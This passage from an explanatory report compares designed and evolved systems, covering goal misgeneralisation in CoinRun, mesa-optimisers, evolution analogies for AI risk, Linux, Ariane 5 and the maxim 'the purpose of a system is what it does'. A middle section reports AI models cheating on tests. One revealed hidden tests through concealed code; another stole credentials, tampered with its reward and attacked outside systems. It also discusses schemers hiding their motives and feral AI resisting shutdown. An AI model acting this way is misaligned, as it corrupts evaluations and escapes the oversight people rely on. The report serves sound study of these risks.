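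The two networks produced almost identical images but represented them differently. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth and leave the rest recognisable. Similar changes to the network trained by gradient descent distorted the image in ways that did not correspond to parts of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because information about one thing lies in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because unrelated things share the same parts. They suggest that large networks have the same defect and that it may make them worse at learning and at handling new situations.

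Here the network produced by selection was the tidier one, so tangled structure does not come only from selection. How each network arrived at its picture probably mattered more. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and bred from whatever looked promising, whereas gradient descent had one picture to match. The experiment is weaker evidence about large networks. A network that draws a single skull never has to draw it with its mouth open, but a language model processes the same words and ideas in many combinations, which might favour reusable parts.

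Researchers can also push training towards separable parts, much as Clune and colleagues did by penalising connections in evolved networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while forcing most of the weights to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, which left the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled only the few parts in a circuit, the model did the task very badly.

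One such task is to close a quoted string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has one channel that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later component finds the opening mark, skips the text in between, and copies the mark's type to the end. A person can read this circuit almost like a wiring diagram, which nobody could do with Thompson's evolved circuit.

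*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, examines single weights. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

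The sparse models need much more computing power to perform as well as dense ones, so developers have little commercial reason to use them. Gao and colleagues are also training sparse models with "bridges", which translate between the internal states of a sparse model and those of an existing dense model. If this works at scale, researchers could use the sparse model to help them understand the dense one. So far the clearest circuits do small jobs like matching quotation marks, and researchers are still far from being able to identify a large model's goals.

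### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that a network might acquire a goal of its own. The paper distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what people or a training process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would do so. But the cap doesn't search for anything, so it has no goal in this sense.

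"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internally represented objective. This definition is stricter than Nagel's behavioural tests, which a thermostat passes even though it does not compare plans.

Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the network it finds might also be an optimiser, since planning is a good way to do many tasks. They call such a network a "mesa-optimizer". Its objective is whatever produced good results in training, and the programmers never specify it directly.

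Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. The network would earn the same reward whether it searched for routes to doors or to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network that searched for red things would plan a good route to the furniture. After training, the network's choices depend on the objective in its own search and no longer on the reward. They also describe a more troubling possibility, in which a network models the training process well enough to seek a high score only as a means to some other end.

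"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) uses evolution to illustrate the idea, describing plants as carrying out responses that selection has already fixed and humans as making new plans for ends that differ from reproduction. A footnote warns that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny, and the paper relies on other arguments for its case. It cites programs with search built in and networks that had learned to run optimisation algorithms, but describes the conditions for mesa-optimisation as very poorly understood.

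Later work on chess supports part of their argument. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the program Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a strong move without any separate search. They could often predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity, and disturbing that activity made its choice of move worse. This suggests that training produced some ability to look ahead. But that ability helped the network play good chess, which is what its developers wanted, so the result is not evidence of a goal that differs from theirs.

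### The coin at the end of the level

A network can have a divergent goal whether or not it searches for plans. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first clear experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, so the network cannot succeed by memorising moves. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

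The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Its apparent goal was to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from ordinary failure, in which a network in unfamiliar conditions just gets stuck or dies. The mayflies that perform their whole laying sequence on a road also act competently towards the wrong goal.

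They got similar results in other games:

- In one maze, the training levels always had a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the network went to the corner.
- In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the network chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- In a third game only opening chests earned points, and each chest needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. With twice as many keys as chests, the network often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

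The yellow gem raises the same difficulty as Dennett's coin detector in Panama. Training did not settle whether the reward was for being yellow or for being a line, so whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the developers intended. The keys are different because the network kept pursuing a means after it had stopped serving the end.

The coin problem was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network missed it far less often, as the example with two weights would suggest. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper from DeepMind, reports a repeat of the experiment in which scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to collect coins anywhere. The cheese problem was harder to reduce, and the network kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite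 a large region.

These remedies work if developers know which cue has become a proxy. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method for cases where they have no new rewards to give. After the usual training, the network continued to learn, without any information about reward, on levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end, and it went for the coin. The method requires such levels, so it helps less with a difference that first appears when the system is in use.

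### Does the comparison with evolution hold?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AI is grown rather than crafted. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that developers can use gradient descent without understanding intelligence, just as natural selection produced intelligent humans without understanding it. Another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, concludes that developers are in the position of natural selection rather than that of an engineer. Its guess is that today's systems are acquiring shallow impulses, somewhat like a squirrel's, and that a much more capable system might inherit a collection of badly aimed goals from them.

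Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from natural selection, but they think some of the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that humans acquired love and friendship under particular conditions, such as living in small groups whose members had to cooperate, compete and find mates. AI systems learn from synthetic tasks and human text, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect the same feelings in them. It is therefore not enough for a critic to show that AI training is unlike evolution, because the difference might lead to stranger goals as easily as to safer ones.

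Reviewers have mostly criticised the inference from biology to AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises the book as claiming that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other settings. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book barely justifies its claim that AI will end up with bizarre preferences however people train it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a task resembles selective breeding, in which somebody picks the trait, more than natural selection.

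Breeding is the closer comparison, but it is only partly reassuring. A breeder who wants pale moths can see which ones are pale, whereas a developer who wants an honest model can select only for answers that look honest to the person or program scoring them. Those answers may still be dishonest, just as GenProg's program passed every test for a sorted list by returning an empty one.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes a more detailed objection. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas while the methods for keeping its goals safe stop working. People who expect it often cite how quickly humans developed technology after evolving slowly. Pope replies that the human case had a cause that AI training lacks. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty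 years, and death then erases the results. Natural selection makes one adjustment to the genome in that time. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, progress became about 100,000 times faster. Developers already keep what a network learns from one training step to the next, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to preserve it.

Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. Selection supplied the brain's learning machinery, but each person today learned in modern surroundings, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. Low human fertility is therefore the result of two training runs in different conditions, so it does not show what one trained system does when its input changes.

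This is a good objection to using human fertility as evidence, but it doesn't apply to the mayfly, whose response to polarised light stays the same when conditions change. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* adds that Pope's standard would rule out most comparisons with the past, since the earlier case nearly always has some cause that the present one lacks.

Much of this dispute is unnecessary because in CoinRun, gradient descent itself produced a skilled system with the wrong goal. Neither evolution nor CoinRun shows how often this happens in large models or how far their goals depart from what developers intended. CoinRun is also evidence against the strongest claims of unpredictability, because a person who knew where the coins were in training could have listed "go right" among the likely results. Such predictions become harder when the training data includes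 a large part of everything people have written.

### When a network pursues the score

The network trained on CoinRun received only the game's pixels, but a language model is trained on text about tests, examiners and rewards, so it can aim directly at a good score. No animal could easily aim at its own fitness in this way.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats motives as things that training selects according to the behaviour they produce. Take a model that writes code and earns a reward for each test its program passes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that could do equally well:

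- A *fitness-seeker* wants the reward itself, or the influence on the finished model that comes with it.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run and earns the reward so that it will have the power to get it later.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims that happen to pay off, such as writing the expected answers straight into the program or flattering the user.

All three kinds of motive produce the same rewarded behaviour, so the reward doesn't determine which one a model acquires. That may depend on how easily gradient descent finds each motive, or on what the model was like beforehand. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the first family includes more than wanting reward, because a model might aim at other things closely tied to being selected.

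Current models do exploit scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

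METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
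|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success measures how well the model gets past the test. The result also doesn't show why the model cheats, since a fitness-seeker and a kludge would both do so. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats.

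Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the motive more directly in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large language model, which they call Hacker-Opus, with extensive reinforcement learning in 80 environments that they knew were open to cheating. The environments came from real training, so the experiment imitates what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

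Hacker-Opus learned to cheat during training, then did much worse in simulated tests. In one simulation, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and that everything outside the test was off limits. It attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real. In others, it stole passwords and other credentials to reach an answer key, interfered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning strongly emphasised getting a high score. The version before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

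Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. This fits a fitness-seeker better than a schemer, although a successful schemer would be hard to detect. Its aim ended with the task, which is one of the limits of a bounded purpose, but there was no comparable limit on what the model would do to achieve that aim.

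The CoinRun network pursued something that had accompanied the reward, whereas Hacker-Opus pursued the reward itself, which did not measure what the developers had wanted it to. Better evidence about goals would not have helped if the reward was wrong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished these problems in 2019. They called a mismatch between the reward and the programmers' intention a failure of "outer alignment", and a mismatch between the reward and the network's own objective a failure of "inner alignment".

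The study describes only one model, which the researchers deliberately trained in settings that rewarded cheating. Comparing it with the earlier version does not by itself separate the effects of cheating from the effects of so much additional training. Qi and colleagues suggest only tentatively that rewarded cheating may explain recent incidents in which AI systems attacked outside networks during tests.

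### Will competition make AI selfish?

Selection also happens after training, when developers and customers choose among finished systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that this selection will favour selfish systems. Lewontin's three conditions hold, because AI systems differ, some are more successful, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to hand more decisions to whichever systems work best, and he expects those systems to be deceptive and seek power, because selection usually produces selfish organisms.

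In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. Dog breeding satisfies those conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. The conclusion depends on *blind* selection, in which nobody decides what counts as success.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI systems currently meet this test because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and make large changes on purpose, so AI's history resembles ordinary evolution even less.

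Competition need not change this. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has so many uses and its makers understand it less well. But people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They sometimes produced harmful results, such as poisonous potatoes, without breeding for selfishness.

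Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Hacker-Opus suggests that selection can also produce dangerous systems when nobody intends it. Its training selected for high scores and produced a model that attacked other people's computers but showed no sign of caring about its own survival. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that human-controlled selection need not produce selfishness, but it also suggests that worrying only about selfishness is too narrow.

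Domestication also requires breeders to recognise the animals they don't want. Hendrycks notes that a model might hide its motives to survive selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model would already have to be selfish to do this, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply is a good objection to a purely evolutionary account of where selfishness comes from, but developers can take less comfort from it, because they have to detect unwanted motives whatever their origin. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and said it might worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, in case that model had learned to avoid detection.

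Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", and blind selection could favour the ones that resisted being switched off. A system that redesigned itself, however, could choose its changes deliberately. Harris (2026) has begun to model this mathematically. In the model, AI programs design their own descendants, so directed changes replace random mutations. People no longer control how the programs reproduce, but they keep partial control by deciding how much computing power each program receives.

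## Do designed systems run as designed?

This report has so far treated machines as the clear case, in which an engineer knew what every part was for. That description fits a thermostat much better than an operating system or a power grid. Thousands of people build such systems over decades, and few of them understand more than a small portion. Many parts remain because they worked and nobody wanted to risk replacing them, so these large systems are partly selected as well as designed.

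### Selection within engineering

Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and modify, soon outgrew what one person could plan. Zimmer's *Linux Versus E. coli* (2010) recounts that it grew from about 10,000 lines of code in 1991, when the student Linus Torvalds released the first version, to over 12 million by 2010. The Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026) counted 259,939 functions, or named blocks of code that other code can call, in the Linux kernel in January 2026. At five minutes per function, one person would need more than ten years of full-time work to read them all once.

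People who maintain such a system mostly make small changes and keep the ones that work. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, describe computer security this way. Engineers add defences as new threats appear, so each defence has a purpose but nobody has planned the whole. Unlike natural selection, engineers could in principle replace everything at once, but in practice what is already there limits them. The defences can also interfere with one another. For example, when an institution requires a second proof of identity at each login, users may stop choosing strong passwords.

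Solé and Valverde (2019) argue in *Evolving complexity* that programmers tinker much as Jacob said evolution does. They treat a software project as a network in which each file links to the files it depends on. A few files have many dependents. The share of files with at least *k* dependents falls roughly as 1/*k*, so files with 100 or more are about a tenth as common as files with ten or more. The number of files that each file depends on varies much less.

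A simple model of copying reproduces this pattern. The project grows by one file at a time. The programmer picks *m* existing files at random, links the new file to each with probability *p*, and copies each of their own links with probability *q*. If *n* is the number of files and *K* is the average number of links per file, then

*n* d*K*/d*n* = *mp* − (1 − *mq*)*K*

When *mq* is less than 1, the average *K* settles at *mp*/(1 − *mq*). With *m* = 2, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, it settles at 5. If *q* rises to 0.5, *mq* is exactly 1 and *K* never settles, but it grows by only about 0.7 each time the project doubles in size. If *q* is higher, links multiply until nearly everything depends on everything else. Solé and Valverde report that real software seems to grow with *mq* close to 1.

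The model contains no information about what any file does, yet it also produces clusters of closely connected files. Solé and Valverde conclude that such modules can be by-products of copying, like the spandrels of St Mark's. Their result is a good reason not to treat every module as evidence of planning, but it does not show that programmers ignored function. Other processes might produce the same statistics, and a programmer who copies a file usually picks one that already does something similar.

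Solé and Valverde also explain why engineers would work like this. At the start of a project, programmers have a good picture of the whole. As the project grows, they lose that picture and find it harder to predict how the parts will interact, so it becomes safer to start from code that has proved reliable. Shortcuts between modules also accumulate, so a change in one module can affect distant ones.

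In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, Wasserman (2025) goes further and doubts that foresight explains much of human invention. One of his examples is the violin. Nia and colleagues studied the sound holes of 470 violins and traced how the round openings in medieval fiddles gradually became the long f-shaped holes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which made the instruments more powerful. They found that the change up to the sixteenth century was consistent with small copying accidents, followed by a preference for the more powerful instruments. The violin's outline also changed, although experts do not think it has much effect on the sound. Apprentices seem to have copied the quirks of their masters' instruments, so the quirks spread much as a harmless mutation can spread by drift through a small population.

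Gradual change is weaker evidence against foresight than Wasserman suggests. A maker who suspected that longer sound holes would make a violin louder might also have lengthened them a little at a time, since a spoiled violin is expensive. Post-it notes, another of his examples, involved both accident and foresight. Spencer Silver invented the weak glue by accident, and neither he nor his colleague Art Fry foresaw the product. But Fry already wanted bookmarks that would stay in his hymn book when he thought of using the glue.

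Wasserman accepts that tinkerers may have become engineers over time as people passed on spoken instructions, diagrams and prototypes. But he would explain even an engineer's planning by the past consequences of similar behaviour. People can still plan, though he may be right about how they acquire that ability.

Users also select among finished products. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* describes how Sergei Maslov and Tin Yau Pang compared how often components survive in bacterial genomes and on Linux computers. In both, the most widespread components were generally ones that many others depended on. Software can therefore spread to millions of computers even though hardly any of their owners chose it or know what it does.

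### A bacterium and an operating system

*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2010) compared the network through which genes of *E. coli* switch other genes on and off with the call graph of the Linux kernel, which records which functions call which others. The parts of the bacterium's network were more separate than those of the kernel's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if design produced tidy systems and selection produced tangled ones.

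The researchers sorted the members of both networks into three levels. In Zimmer's account, "master regulators" control others but nothing in the network controls them, "middle managers" control others and are themselves under control, and "workhorses" control nothing. The call graph contained 12,391 functions. To measure overlap, the researchers followed the links down from each master regulator and checked how far the resulting modules shared members. Zimmer gives these results:

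| | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators and middle managers | Under 5% | Over 80% |
| Modules that overlap with others | 5% | About 80% |
| Oldest parts | Workhorses | Often master regulators or middle managers |
| Change in old parts | Little | Extensive rewriting |

*Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010) compares the network of the bacterium *E. coli* to a pyramid and Linux's to an inverted one. In *E. coli*, a few regulators control many specialised genes, while in Linux many high-level routines rely on a few generic ones at the bottom. Mark Gerstein, the study's senior author, explains that software engineers save time and money by building on existing routines.

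An error in a shared routine can affect everything that uses it. In Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows*, Gerstein said that organisms have more redundancy and less reuse than computers. Yan added that this makes organisms less efficient, because they may make two separate sets of proteins where a computer would use much of the same code twice.

Foresight may help explain why Linux can tolerate so much overlap. Mutations occur regardless of which jobs depend on a gene, so a change to a gene with many jobs will usually damage at least one of them. A programmer who changes a shared routine can look up what calls it, adjust those callers and test the result before release. Consistent with this, *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* reports that highly connected generic functions changed rapidly in Linux, while selection tightly constrained the hubs of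 the bacterial network. Designers can manage overlap, so a designed system can have more of it than a selected one.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The bacterial network shows only which genes switch others on or off. Genes in separate modules may still make proteins that affect each other, as clotting and inflammation proteins do in human blood. A call graph taken from source code can also be incomplete. The Shape of Code notes that programs often make calls through pointers, and the source may not show which function such a call will reach. Zimmer adds that the human genome, in which a typical gene has many switches, might look more like Linux.

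Later evidence also makes the link between reuse and fragility less clear. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) examined 14 releases of Debian, a large collection of software packages built around Linux. In the first release, about 80 per cent of the 486 packages had no other package depending on them. That share fell in later releases, so reuse increased. Yet the network also became more modular, with its modularity score, *Q*, rising from about 0.5 to 0.7 over the last six releases.

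To measure vulnerability, Villegas and colleagues removed a package at random, then removed every package that could not work without it, and repeated this thousands of times. The share of packages lost fell over Debian's history. But the system also grew enormously, so a smaller share can still be a larger number of packages, and large cascades became more common relative to small ones. More reuse evidently need not make a whole system more fragile, but it can make particular failures spread further.

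### Interactions that nobody foresaw

Even if engineers understand every part, they may not foresee what the parts will do together. A system with 1,000 parts has nearly 500,000 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, but engineers can't easily tell in advance which ones do.

The sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on this difficulty in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a system with *complex interactions*, parts can affect each other in unfamiliar ways that operators cannot immediately see or understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely stops the others. Perrow argued that systems with both properties, such as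 nuclear power stations, will occasionally have accidents in which several small failures combine in a way that nobody anticipated. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, although they may be rare.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, which was a reliable proxy for its position as long as the valve worked. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

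Adding safety devices doesn't always solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. But Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems, and flying has since become much safer. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow had given no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that few accidents fit the theory. Perrow accepted that most accidents begin with the failure of a part and develop in ways that people can anticipate.

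In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a physician who studied safety, argued more broadly that complex systems always contain faults and normally run in a degraded state. They keep working because they have spare capacity and people notice problems and work around them. Removing every fault would be too expensive, and a fault that is harmless alone is hard to recognise as a danger. Repairs can also introduce new faults. In Cook's view, a catastrophe usually requires several faults to combine.

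Arithmetic makes the claim about normal operation plausible. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts and each is faulty one per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten parts are faulty at any moment, and the chance that none is faulty is about one in 23,000. The plant may still serve its purpose, but it almost never matches its plans exactly.

Cook's essay lists conclusions from experience without testing them, but it contains a useful warning for accident investigators. They will almost always find faults, but they might have found just as many the day before, when nothing went wrong. To explain the accident, they have to show why those faults mattered this time.

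### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its explanation the following month in *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*.

The rocket carried two identical units that measured its position and movement, one in use and one on standby. Both ran software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running briefly after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this feature. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

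The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. The programmers had protected four of seven similar conversions against numbers too large for the format. They left this one unprotected because they believed the number would stay well within the limit and they wanted to leave the computer some spare capacity. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast.

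About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number exceeded the limit and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air began to tear it apart.

The designers had expected an error of this kind to come from a random hardware fault in one unit. A duplicate unit protects well against such faults. If each unit failed independently on one flight in 100, both would fail on only one flight in 10,000. But the duplicate did not protect against a software error, because both units ran the same program on almost the same data.

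People wrote the routine with foresight for Ariane 4 and kept it on Ariane 5 largely because it had worked before. Like the mayfly's response to polarised light, it worked until the surroundings changed. The accident also fits Cook's claim, because the unprotected conversion had been present throughout years of successful flights.

The Ariane 5 accident only partly supports Perrow's argument. The failure spread through a tightly coupled system too quickly for anyone to intervene, and a backup and a diagnostic message contributed in ways their designers had not foreseen. But the accident was not inevitable. The board found that a test of the units with Ariane 5's expected flight path could have exposed the error, but nobody had run one.

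### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

If a system does not do what its designers intended, one response is to ignore their intentions. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations), used the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought observing results was a better starting point than trusting claims of good intentions.

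Scott Alexander argues against the maxim in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that a cancer hospital may cure only two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as possible, and cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, but only as a side effect of transporting people. Alexander complains that people mostly use the maxim to pick the effect they like least and accuse somebody of wanting it.

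One reader replied that the hospital really is designed to cure 66 per cent of patients, given its money, doctors and approved medicines. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title abbreviates the maxim, Alexander predicts that the hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients if someone offered one. He also predicts that if the cure rate were rising to 70 per cent and someone proposed a way to bring it back down to 66, the managers would dismiss that person. This resembles Nagel's tests for goals. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature in both directions, but a hospital does not try to restore its usual cure rate after an improvement.

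Another version of the maxim is that there is no point in attributing to a system a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Alexander replies that we can still use such a purpose to predict the system's behaviour. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but someone who knows it is trying can expect it to question security staff and intercept messages.

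Aashish Reddy gives the most useful defence in *Come On Scott Alexander*. Reddy agrees that results are a poor guide to purpose when hard constraints produce them. No reorganisation would allow a hospital to cure everyone. But a civil service that rewards caution and punishes mistakes will change slowly even if its leaders say they want rapid innovation. It could get a different result by changing what it rewards, so its results are better evidence of what it is set up to do.

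Reddy's distinction still does not separate purposes from side effects, because incentives can also have effects that nobody wants. Leah Libresco Sargeant, another of Alexander's readers, suggests asking whether the system would switch if it could do the same good without the harm. New York could presumably run cleaner buses without giving up anything it wants from a bus service, so by this test the emissions would not be a purpose.

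Alexander cautions that a system may have no single purpose. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the donors might agree to stop the salary, but the chief executive might refuse. He makes a similar point about San Francisco, where some groups build homeless shelters and others oppose forcing people into them. Homelessness may last longer as a result, although neither side wants that. Similarly, a mouse's birth weight can result from one gene that raises it and another that lowers it, and it would be a mistake to infer that either gene's function is to produce the intermediate weight.

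Part of the dispute is about words. Alexander treats "purpose" and "goal" as synonyms. Reddy thinks that goals belong to individuals, whereas a system's purpose is the role that justifies its continued existence. This is close to the selected-effect sense of function, in which an outcome is part of an organisation's function if it helps explain why people have kept the organisation as it is. To show this, we need to know who could have changed the organisation, what they knew, and what they chose to protect.

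The survival of a system with known faults is weak evidence that anyone values them. Replacing the system may cost more than tolerating the faults, or people may disagree about what should replace it. The evidence is stronger if those in charge reject an affordable way to remove the bad outcome, or if they remove it and then bring it back. The outcome may also be valuable. One of Alexander's readers points out that a reformer who knows only a system's official purpose may destroy something useful that it does unofficially.

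Beer's maxim works best as advice about where to start when no reliable account of intentions exists. Alexander accepts that it may be reasonable in cybernetics to treat a system as a closed box and study only its behaviour. Biologists often have to work this way, since organisms come without plans. But people can usually also read the plans for an engineered system or a government policy, ask who argued for them and see what happened when someone proposed a change.

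### How far design and selection are matters of degree

"Designed" and "selected" describe how a feature came to be present, so both words can apply to the same machine. The difference depends on how much of the feature's present effect somebody predicted and how much people discovered by trying it. Engineers had predicted what the alignment routine would do on Ariane 4, but for Ariane 5 they relied on its record. Most engineering lies between these cases, because engineers predict roughly what a part will do and then use tests to decide whether to keep it.

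The same system can also be more designed in some respects than in others. People decided in advance that Linux should run computers and that Ariane 5 should put satellites into orbit. They foresaw much less about how thousands of functions in Linux would come to depend on one another, or what an old routine would do on Ariane 5's new flight path.

Even so, engineers can review the reasons for a design, which natural selection cannot do. After the accident, the board looked up why the alignment routine kept running, saw that the reason no longer applied, and recommended switching it off immediately after lift-off. A machine's stated purpose is therefore often a better guide to which faults its makers will correct than to how it will behave in untested conditions.

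## How can one tell which description fits a system?

When there are no good records of why a system's parts are there, a researcher who wants to predict its behavior has to examine the system itself. The researcher can look for traces of its history, disturb it, make its usual outcome worthless, or put it in conditions its past did not include. These tests reveal different things, so a system may look purposeful on one test but not on another.

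### Reading history from structure

Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, imagines a laboratory with 50 naturally evolved organisms and 50 engineered ones that scientists must sort by origin. He argues that no method could sort them correctly in every case if both origins are equally likely beforehand and both processes have unlimited computation.

His argument rests partly on the observation that either selection or design could explain most clues. Flightless birds still have wings because selection has not removed them, and aircraft still had ashtrays after smoking ended because a redesign costs money. Related species share DNA through common descent, while successive versions of Windows share code because programmers reused it. A badly made part may come from a process without foresight or from an engineer with little skill.

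A few clues point to design more decisively. Geneticists have written text into the DNA of living organisms, and a long readable message there would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Yampolskiy also considers parts that selection could never build because every intermediate step would lower fitness, but he leaves open whether any exist.

The problem is easier in practice than in Yampolskiy's scenario, where scientists see each organism in isolation. Biologists can usually compare an organism with its living and fossil relatives and work out the order in which its features appeared. Yampolskiy also counts an organism as engineered if an intentional agent contributed anything to it, which makes the answer less useful. By that standard the bacterium with 57 codons is engineered, although selection produced nearly all its proteins. It is more informative to ask what preserved each feature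 and under which conditions. The answers also help in choosing where to test the system next.

### Disturbing one thing at a time

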